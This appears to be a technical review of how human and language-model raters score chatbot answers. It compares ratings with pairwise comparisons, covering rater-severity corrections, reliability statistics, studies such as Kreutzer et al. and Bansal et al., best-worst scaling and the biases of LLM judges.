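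Sachdeva and Boudol used the method to estimate language models' severity on the same scale as human raters', fixing the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from the human raters. This offers a way to combine human and model scores, which otherwise have different offsets. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52), which here means less likely to call a comment hateful.

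The thresholds can also show that a rating scale is working badly. When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to ratings from nine language models alone, the thresholds for a question about violence were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that some middle grade is never the most likely one at any level of hatefulness. The nine models still agreed well on the question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring grades, as the dataset's creators had done for the human ratings when they reduced a question about genocide from five grades to two.

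Developers who need a score on the original scale can compute a "fair average", as *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does for essays by language learners. This is the average grade an output would receive from a rater of average severity. It corrects for severity but again treats the steps between grades as equal. Using $q_n$ as the training target avoids this assumption.

Joint models still fail if raters vary in ways the models leave out. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of these models hold a rater's severity constant across the people being assessed and ignore the order of scoring. A rater whose severity drifts over time, or who is strict only with one kind of answer, violates these assumptions.

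### If raters' scales are arbitrary

Many researchers have concluded, more pessimistically, that only each rater's ranking of outputs seems usable. If a rater's scale can be any increasing function of quality, the same three outputs could get scores of 1, 2 and 3 or of 1, 2 and 90, so the size of a gap between scores isn't a definite measure of the difference in quality. If two raters score one output each, there isn't even a ranking, and on this view their scores are no better than chance for deciding which output is better.

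Wang and Shah accept the premise but prove that the conclusion is false. In their basic setting, two outputs are randomly assigned to two raters, A and B, who score one each. Each rater's scale is fixed and strictly increasing, but nothing else is known about it. No deterministic rule is guaranteed to pick the better output more often than a coin toss would. Choosing the output with the higher score fails, for example, if B's scores are always above A's, because the output B rates then wins whatever its quality.

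A rule that involves chance can do better. If the scores differ by $g$, it chooses the higher-scored output with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

Suppose A and B, again without the ceiling, score two outputs of quality 1 and 0. If A scores the better output and B the worse one, the scores are 4 and 5. The better output is behind by 1, and the rule picks it with probability 0.25. If the raters swap, the better output gets 6 and the worse one 3. The better output is then ahead by 3, and the rule picks it with probability 0.875. Averaged over the two assignments, the rule is right 56% of the time.

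This works for any pair of increasing scales. Each rater would give the better output a higher score than the worse one, so if one assignment of raters to outputs puts the outputs in the wrong order, the opposite assignment puts them in the right order with a larger gap. The rule gives more weight to larger gaps, so it gains more from the right order than it loses from the wrong one. Wang and Shah extend the result to noisy scores and to many raters who each see one of two outputs. For longer lists in which each rater scores a pair, they show that a similar method beats every method based on rankings alone if all true orders are equally likely.

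The gain is small. In a simulation with one biased rater, the rule was right about 54% of the time. The rule also loses accuracy when raters are perfectly calibrated. It was then right about 62% of the time, while simply choosing the higher score would always have been right. The method requires random assignment and a strictly increasing scale, which a five-point scale with rounding and a ceiling doesn't provide. Without a strictly increasing scale, the argument guarantees only that the rule is no worse than guessing. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. Their result refutes the claim that gaps between scores are worthless, but a developer who can estimate raters' offsets from shared outputs would gain much more by doing so.

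### Getting comparable scores in the first place

Labelled anchors describe what particular grades mean. In OpenAI's summarisation project, a coherence score of 1 meant "impossible to understand" and 7 meant "perfectly clear", and a summary with any statement missing from the source could score at most 5 for accuracy. Most raters still gave many 7s, and some raters were stricter than others.

Training can get raters to interpret the instructions the same way. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, had both raters score the same 10 responses before the main work and discuss any scores that differed by two points or more. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86 after three raters discussed their disagreements. Some of the increase was automatic, because the raters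 had to keep going until their scores were within a point of each other. For *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, annotators consulted a long guidance document that changed over time and compared images for the same prompt as they scored them.

Gold items are outputs whose scores the developer has already settled, mixed in with the other outputs a rater scores. A rater's average deviation from those scores estimates their offset, and the scatter around that average shows how inconsistent they are. Settling the scores is easier for factual answers than for poems, which may have no right score.

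Anchoring vignettes can correct for differences between raters without a settled score. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated five short descriptions of imaginary people who lacked clean water, ranging from a woman whose preferred candidate was about to win to a man who could not vote and suffered in silence.

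The researchers then replaced the grade each person gave themselves with its position among the grades that person gave the vignettes: 1 if it was below the lowest vignette, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the lowest and the next, and so on. This reversed the order of the two countries. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had graded themselves below the man who suffered in silence.

For chatbot answers, the vignettes could be two reference answers that every rater scores. If a rater gives them $z_1$ and $z_2$, a simplified formula from King and colleagues converts any other score $s$ to

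$$\frac{s - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}.$$

This solves the case that z-scores could not. If the references have qualities of −1 and 0, A gives them 2 and 3, and A's scores of 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1 and 2. If B uses the scale as A does, B also gives the references 2 and 3. B's scores of 4, 5 and 5 then become 2, 3 and 3, so B's worst answer correctly gets the same score as A's best. If B is lenient, B gives the references 4 and 5, and the same scores become 0, 1 and 1. Only the difference lost at the ceiling is not recovered.

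The method assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else, and that everyone sees the same quality in a given vignette. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested health vignettes on 52,388 people in 10 countries. The first assumption held up fairly well, but people from different countries and social groups understood the same vignette differently. Experts and novices could likewise disagree about how good a reference answer is.

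Written explanations can add information that the grades lack. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) has a language model use an annotator's explanation to convert their grade, one of four, into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers wanted to preserve real differences of opinion, and the finer scores left agreement between annotators about the same.

Developers can also drop raters. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) excluded an annotator who marked far more errors than the others (2.28 standard deviations above the mean) and whose scores had an unusual distribution. Neither fact shows that the annotator was inconsistent, and they may have been the most thorough. A model can correct the scores of a severe but consistent rater, so it makes more sense to drop raters who contradict themselves or miss obvious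 gold items. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure, but this would flag someone even when all the raters are good.

### Reward models that account for the rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adds a correction to a finished reward model. For each rater, it fits a straight line that predicts their scores from the model's rewards, with an offset and a slope like those in the previous section. A line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, so the method pulls it towards the average line. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

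$$\omega_r = \frac{B}{B + V_r},$$

where $B$ is the true variance between raters and $V_r$ is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. With many scores $V_r$ is small, and the rater's own line counts for almost everything.

Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a public dataset. The typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with separate lines and 23.3 with the weighted lines. Most of this 8.6% improvement came from correcting offsets, which alone gave 7.5%. The method needed at least five scores per rater, and with about three it did worse than the common line. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The method pulls people with few scores most strongly towards the average, which could disadvantage minorities who are rare in the data.

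The correction predicts what a particular person will say, but it does not change the ranking of answers, because a line with a positive slope preserves order. Best-of-n therefore picks the same answer as before, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel comparisons and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy on pairs from unseen users by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. Some of that gain may come from replacing noisy human labels with a reward model's more consistent ones, which could help even without the rater correction.

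A developer training on scores could instead account for differences between raters while training the reward model, by replacing $q_n$ in the ordered logit with the reward $r(x,y)$ and learning each rater's thresholds along with it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does something similar for graded comparisons, learning the thresholds between grades together with the reward. With ratings, the reward model could help compare raters even if they scored none of the same outputs, because it gives similar answers similar rewards. But if only one rater covered a whole topic, the model could not distinguish that rater's leniency from better answers.

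## Whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings

Developers who train on comparisons often say that people compare more reliably than they rate. This can mean that people agree more with each other when they compare, that they agree more with their own earlier judgements, or that they find the task easier. Developers also expect comparisons to produce a better reward model. None of these claims guarantees the others. For example, raters who all prefer confident-sounding answers agree with each other, but a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward confidence.

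### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how much different raters agree, and intra-rater reliability is how much one rater agrees with their own earlier judgement of the same output. The simplest measure is the percentage of judgements that match, but this depends on the number of options. Two people picking at random agree half the time when choosing between two answers and one time in seven when choosing from seven grades.

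The agreement rate also depends on how researchers treat ties. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support systems, used three language models as judges. Each pair of models agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate verdict, and on 82% to 91% when the researchers excluded comparisons that either model had called a tie.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of items and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

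$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Two raters who agree on 60% of choices between two answers, where chance alone gives 50%, have a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters. In their basic form, both measures count grades of 1 and 2 as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 1 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. It also works with any number of raters and with missing scores. It is

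$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between judgements of the same output and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two judgements in the data, whichever outputs they belong to. On an interval scale, the disagreement between two scores is their squared difference. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means that the scores have no relation to the outputs, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. Social scientists usually want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

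Raters A and B from the earlier sections gave the same three answers scores of 2, 3, 4 and 4, 5, 5. The squared differences for the three answers are 4, 4 and 1, so $D_o$ is 3. The 15 possible pairs among all six scores have an average squared difference of 2.73, so alpha is $1 - 3/2.73$, or about −0.10. Alpha is this low even though A and B never put two answers in opposite orders. Replacing their raw scores with z-scores raises alpha to 0.89. A low alpha for ratings can therefore reflect differences in how people use the scale. Leniency doesn't lower agreement on comparisons, because it applies equally to both answers.

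Even if individuals agree poorly, their average can be reliable. If one rater's scores have reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters with independent noise has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.23, the average of 16 raters has a reliability of 0.83. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a paper on scoring language learners' speech, reports a reliability of 0.37 for a single rater and 0.98 for the consensus of the raters.

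Raters can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The model's scores correlated with three experts' scores at 0.43 to 0.61, but with five crowd workers' scores at only 0.03 to 0.07. Each panel's combined scores were reliable, so the crowd workers apparently responded consistently to something other than what the experts valued.

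### A direct test with translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same 800 translations. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks and translated each into English with two versions of a translation system. They selected pairs of similar length that differed most in quality according to an automatic measure.

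Sixteen people rated the translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 saw the two translations of a sentence together and chose one or stated no preference. All were university students fluent in both languages, and none saw a correct translation for reference. To measure self-agreement, the researchers showed 200 of the translations twice, or 100 of the pairs in the comparison task. Krippendorff's alpha was as follows:

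| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, with z-scores | 0.28 | – |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| With oneself, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Before any corrections, people agreed with each other about as much when rating as when comparing. Converting the ratings to z-scores raised agreement slightly above the level for comparisons. This improvement over raw ratings was statistically significant, but neither raw nor z-scored ratings differed significantly from comparisons. All the agreement values were well below the usual standard of 0.8.

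The largest gap, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, appeared after the researchers dropped raters who often contradicted themselves. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cite these values as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge, at least for translation. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers used a different cut-off for each task, keeping 8 of the 16 people who rated but only 5 of the 14 who compared. Also, when they instead dropped the items with the most disagreement, keeping at least 70% of items, comparisons scored slightly higher.

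The two filters had different effects because the disagreements had different sources. More people were inconsistent with themselves when giving ratings, so removing them helped a lot. In the comparison task, individuals were more consistent, but they disagreed with each other about some pairs, especially pairs of similar translations that both contained errors.

### Agreement with oneself

People in the translation experiment agreed with themselves more when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40). A gap this large could easily arise by chance with so few people (p = 0.16), so the result doesn't settle whether comparisons are more reliable.

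Other evidence shows that comparisons and ratings are both unstable. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowd workers rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale. When workers rated the same term twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, they changed their score 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They changed scores more often as the interval grew, which suggests that some of the apparent consistency comes from remembering the first answer.

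Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, checked whether verdicts on pairs of answers stayed the same after the two answers swapped places. On difficult tasks, people's verdicts were inconsistent for about 33% of pairs. So people are also inconsistent when they compare answers side by side, though this number isn't comparable with the 37% for ratings, because moving a score by one point is a smaller change than preferring the other answer.

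### Best-worst scaling

The clearest evidence for comparisons comes from best-worst scaling, in which the rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains why this is efficient. If A is the best of four items and D is the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. Two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

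An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. An item that appears eight times and is picked as best four times and as worst once scores $0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375$.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected 20 ratings for each of the 3,207 terms in their study. For best-worst scaling, they made 6,414 sets of four terms and had 10 workers judge each set, so both methods used the same number of responses. To measure split-half reliability, they divided the responses at random into two halves, scored every term from each half, and correlated the two rankings.

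The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was larger for complicated phrases. For phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.91 and 0.78, and for the positive phrases in this group they were 0.79 and 0.17. The difference was also larger with fewer responses. Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.95 with three responses per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

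However, each response in best-worst scaling requires a worker to read four terms and make two choices. At three responses per term, workers read 12 terms for every term in the list, compared with 10 for ratings. This difference hardly matters for single words, which are quick to read. For chatbot answers of several paragraphs, reading may be most of the work, and best-worst scaling would then save little or no time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the mental effort of either task.

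The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary comparisons are better than ratings. Choosing the best and worst of four terms gives much more information than one choice between two. Any two terms in the list could also be compared with each other, whereas chatbot answers to different prompts usually can't be.

### Which task people find easier

Kreutzer and colleagues asked participants to rate how easy their task was, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). The average was 5.69 for comparisons and 4.8 for ratings, so comparing seemed slightly easier. People who rated translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and to score long sentences with only a few serious mistakes. People who compared translations found it hard to choose between ones that were similar or equally bad.

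The difficulty of a comparison therefore depends on the pair. In the study by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of varying ability, but 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model. Same-model pairs are more typical of RLHF, where developers often sample several answers from the model they are training.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, measured ease of use with 360 people. Participants gave feedback to a program, which used it to propose new versions of a news summary or of a photo's colours. Some rated one version at a time on a slider, others chose between two, and the rest used interfaces with more options. People who gave single ratings went through more rounds before they stopped, and they took longer over each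 round with photos but not with summaries.

Some of these differences may come from the program, which used different algorithms for single ratings and for choices between two versions. With summaries, people's satisfaction averaged 64 out of 100 for choices and 57 for single ratings, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this difference is significant. With photos, satisfaction was similar, and people who gave single ratings were more likely to feel that their feedback had been clear. The experiment did not measure whether different people agreed about the same output.

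### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

If both formats measured the same quality accurately, they would favour the same answers. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the two answers in each pair. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons. Scores of 5 and 4 counted as a preference for the first answer, and equal scores counted as a tie. They did the same with judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo on 42,000 pairs.

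The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but its detailed results give them this way round.) Most of the differences involved a tie in one format:

| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
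| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

It is a mild disagreement when one format gives a tie and the other a winner, and some ties are weak evidence about quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings were bunched together, so equal scores were common. In comparisons, the researchers recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order of the answers. The disagreement is more serious when the two formats give opposite winners. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 50% for random choices.

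Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between people's ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%, so changing the format had about the same effect as asking another person. The two figures aren't fully equivalent, because the table combines three people's judgements in each format, which should remove some noise. The format could therefore still have a real effect.

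There are some signs that seeing an alternative may change what people pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions. Annotators also rated the two answers in each pair side by side, and the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings for 58% of pairs. This could mean that the presence of a second answer matters more than whether people give a number or a choice, or it could be noise. A second round of separate ratings would help to distinguish the two explanations.

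The pairs with contradictory verdicts also tended to have closer ratings. More capable models may contradict themselves somewhat less, since the rate for GPT-4 was 50% in a smaller test.

### Which format gives a better reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model to predict the average standardised ratings and another on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then correlated each model's rewards for 1,314 new translations with the number of edits needed to correct each translation. The rank correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Restricting the data to the most self-consistent raters raised the ratings model's correlation to 0.23 and left the other at about 0.13.

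The researchers then used each reward model to train the translation system. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward model trained on ratings and to 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model, gave 27.5.

Differences in human reliability probably don't explain why ratings gave better results. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated judgements, calculated by checking each translation against a correct one. These judgements contained no human inconsistency, but ratings still did better by a similar margin. The correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons, and the BLEU scores were 28.2 and 27.8.

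One possible reason is that 800 translations provide 800 ratings but only 400 comparisons. The correlation test also favours ratings because it ranks translations of different sentences together. As the first section explained, comparisons within a prompt don't determine the overall level of its rewards, so a reward model trained on them may order the translations of each sentence correctly and still do badly on this test.

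Bansal and colleagues found an advantage for comparisons, but it depended on how they measured success. They trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for 553 new prompts. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate:

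| Reward model trained on | People compare the answers | People rate the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each way of evaluating favours the reward model trained on the same kind of data. The advantage is clear when people compare the answers, but is only 0.7 points when people rate them. The comparison-trained model also had more data, with 46,500 comparisons that cost \$600 to collect, against 24,600 ratings that cost \$150.

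The pattern also appeared with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator. It persisted when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the difference between the two loss functions probably doesn't fully explain it. A developer who evaluates models only by comparisons could therefore overestimate how much better it is to train on comparisons than on ratings.

### Language models as judges

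Language models often give two answers the same score, and asking them to compare the answers makes them choose one. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* reports that, when models evaluate essays and other text, comparative methods have repeatedly outperformed scoring each text separately.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ratings and direct comparisons with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores tied on 59.8% of pairs. On the rest, the scores agreed with the reference verdict 75.2% of the time, but breaking the ties at random lowers overall agreement to about 60%. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, though it could declare a tie, and it made better choices overall.

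Forcing a preference is less useful when the answers are equally good. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and recorded which one each of four Llama and Qwen models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately.

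This doesn't prove that separate scores are more accurate. A coarse score may stay the same because it is insensitive to small changes, and a more confident tone might make some answers better. The researchers addressed both problems with a second test, in which the judges had to consider only whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could check.

When both answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the correct verdict was a tie. Separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, while direct comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time. The researchers then made one answer break some of the instructions. If its style was unchanged, both methods usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was also more assertive, separate scores were about as accurate as before, but comparisons became much less accurate, especially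 if that answer broke only one or two instructions.

These results are compatible with the GPT-5 experiment. Comparing answers helps a model detect small differences, which is useful if they affect quality but harmful if they are only stylistic. Tripathi and colleagues tested only open models, so a newer judge might be less affected by such distractions. They left out OpenAI's models partly because the order of the answers strongly influenced those models.

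Comparisons also allow contradictions that separate scores rule out. A judge can prefer A to B and B to C but fail to prefer A to C, which is impossible if each answer has one fixed score. Tripathi and colleagues found this in 10.8% of the cases they tested with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

The order of the answers can have a much larger effect. Feng and colleagues found that swapping two answers produced inconsistent verdicts for 76.2% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44.4% with a small Qwen model and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Asking for both orders reveals these cases but requires twice as many judgments. Stronger models were more consistent, but even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Having a judge write its own scoring criteria first reduced inconsistency between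 the two orders by 16.1%, perhaps because the judge then applied the same standard to every pair.

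## How much information a rating carries compared with a comparison

A rating on a five-point scale has five possible values, and a comparison without ties has two. A rating can therefore carry up to 2.3 bits of information, and a comparison at most one. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the one-bit limit to argue that learning from comparisons may take more human time. But these limits depend only on the number of possible answers, not on how much the answers reveal about quality. Someone who picks one of five grades at random also produces 2.3 bits per rating, even though the ratings reveal nothing about quality.

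### Why ratings might never be worse

A stronger argument for ratings is that any two of them can be converted into a comparison. The ratings can't be recovered from that comparison, because scores of 5 and 4 give the same comparison as scores of 5 and 1. The data-processing inequality, a theorem, states that no calculation on data can add information about what the data measure. So if a comparison is derived only from two ratings, it can't contain more information about the answers than the ratings do.

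Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accept the theorem but reject this use of it. The theorem covers comparisons calculated from ratings, whereas a person who compares two answers directly makes a new judgement. The argument therefore holds only if people compare answers by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. They might instead judge the difference directly, or they might lose precision when they turn an impression into a number. In either case, a direct comparison can contain information that the ratings lack.

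### Seven crowdsourcing experiments

Shah and colleagues tested the premise with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned each of 100 workers to answer the same questions with either numbers or comparisons. They then converted each worker's numbers for consecutive questions into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

Five tasks had correct answers: the fraction of a box that a circle fills, the age of a person in a photo, the distance between two American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the frequency of a piano note. The other two, judging advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results, had no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other. Guessing would give an error of about 50% in either case.

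The researchers published the results again in a longer paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, with some different figures. In each cell below, the first number is for direct comparisons and the second for scores:

| Task | Errors, 2014 paper | Errors, 2015 paper | Median time, 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 s / 181 s |
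| Ages | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s |
| City distances | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 s / 144 s |
| Misspelled words | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 s / 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 s / 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 s / 342 s |
| Search results | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 s / 185 s |

The 2014 paper gives the same times except for scoring distances (305 seconds) and comparing misspellings (144 seconds).

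Direct comparisons produced fewer errors in all seven tasks in the first paper and in six in the second, and they were faster in every task. The premise is false for at least some tasks. Circles are the clearest case, since a person can see which of two circles is bigger without estimating the area of either. But the largest gap in the first paper, 29 points for city distances, shrinks to 3 in the second. Most of the other gaps in the second paper are between two and four points, which could be chance with about 50 workers per format. Judging chatbot answers is probably more like judging taglines than circles, and the format made little difference to errors on taglines.

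Fewer errors per judgement don't guarantee better estimates, because each comparison still has only two possible values. For three tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true value of every item from their combined answers. The table shows the squared error of these estimates, and the Kendall correlation with the true order, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if half are:

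| | Misspelled words | City distances | Piano notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Squared error, scores | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |
| Kendall correlation, comparisons | 0.277 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Kendall correlation, scores | 0.129 | 0.085 | 0.304 |

Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks. Their squared error was much lower for distances, slightly lower for piano notes and about the same for misspellings. This test favours comparisons, however, because the researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1. Rescaling supplies the level and spread of the values, which comparisons don't reveal on their own.

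The result for distances also raises doubt about the revised error rate. A Kendall correlation of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the 2014 figure better than the 2015 figure of 20%. Both could be right if a few workers' wild guesses distorted the averages.

### How the error falls with more data

Shah and colleagues also compared the formats mathematically. Suppose raters give $n$ responses, spread evenly over $d$ items. A rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the rater picks the first item if its quality minus the second item's quality, plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, is positive. This is the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley-Terry model but has normal noise.

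With ratings, each item receives $n/d$ scores, and the mean squared error of their average is

$$\text{error}_{\text{ratings}} = \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

For comparisons, the researchers proved upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error of the best possible method:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

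The number $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise. If some items are far better than others, raters almost always choose them, so it is hard to tell how much better they are.

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, the number of items divided by the number of responses. So once there is enough data for the formulas to apply, the better format depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the size of the dataset. The 2015 paper proves the same rate for a broader class of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

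The bounds are too far apart to show how low the noise in comparisons must be. Even when $\kappa$ is at its largest, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. The researchers therefore suggest a pilot study, in which developers collect a few judgements of each kind for items whose true values they know and use them to estimate the noise. The theorem also assumes that raters can compare any two items, even answers to different prompts.

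### Two equally good answers

The boundary can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between answers A and B. If one rater scores both, the difference between the scores is $\Delta$ plus noise with variance $2\sigma_c^2$. Statisticians measure how much such data reveal about $\Delta$ with the Fisher information, which is the reciprocal of the variance of the best estimate in large samples. For two ratings it is

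$$I_{\text{ratings}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_c^2}.$$

Now suppose a developer keeps only the order of the two scores. The probability that A scores higher is $p(\Delta) = \Phi\big(\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an outcome with two values, the Fisher information is the squared slope of $p$ divided by $p(1-p)$. If the answers are equally good, $p$ is 1/2 and its slope is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,\sigma_c)$, so

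$$I_{\text{sorted}} = \frac{1/(4\pi\sigma_c^2)}{1/4} = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma_c^2} = \frac{2}{\pi}\, I_{\text{ratings}}.$$

Sorting the ratings therefore keeps $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of their information about the difference.

A direct comparison has its own noise, $\sigma_o$, and the same calculation gives it an information of $2/(\pi\sigma_o^2)$. This is more than the two ratings provide if

$$\sigma_o < \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\sigma_c \approx 1.13\,\sigma_c.$$

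If people compared two answers by scoring each one first, $\sigma_o$ would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about $1.41\,\sigma_c$. Direct comparisons must therefore be about 20% less noisy than sorted ratings to make up for having only two possible values.

Suppose the noise in a rating has a standard deviation of one grade, and a developer wants to estimate the difference in quality between two responses to within a standard error of 0.1. This takes 200 pairs of ratings. If the developer keeps only which rating in each pair is higher, it takes about 314 pairs. If the noise in a direct comparison also has a standard deviation of one grade, about 157 comparisons are enough.

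If a comparison takes half as long as two ratings, a developer can collect twice as many comparisons as pairs of ratings in the same time, and the limit on $\sigma_o$ rises from 1.13 to about 1.60 times $\sigma_c$. The limit also rises if different people rate the two answers, because the raters' offsets then add noise to the difference between the scores.

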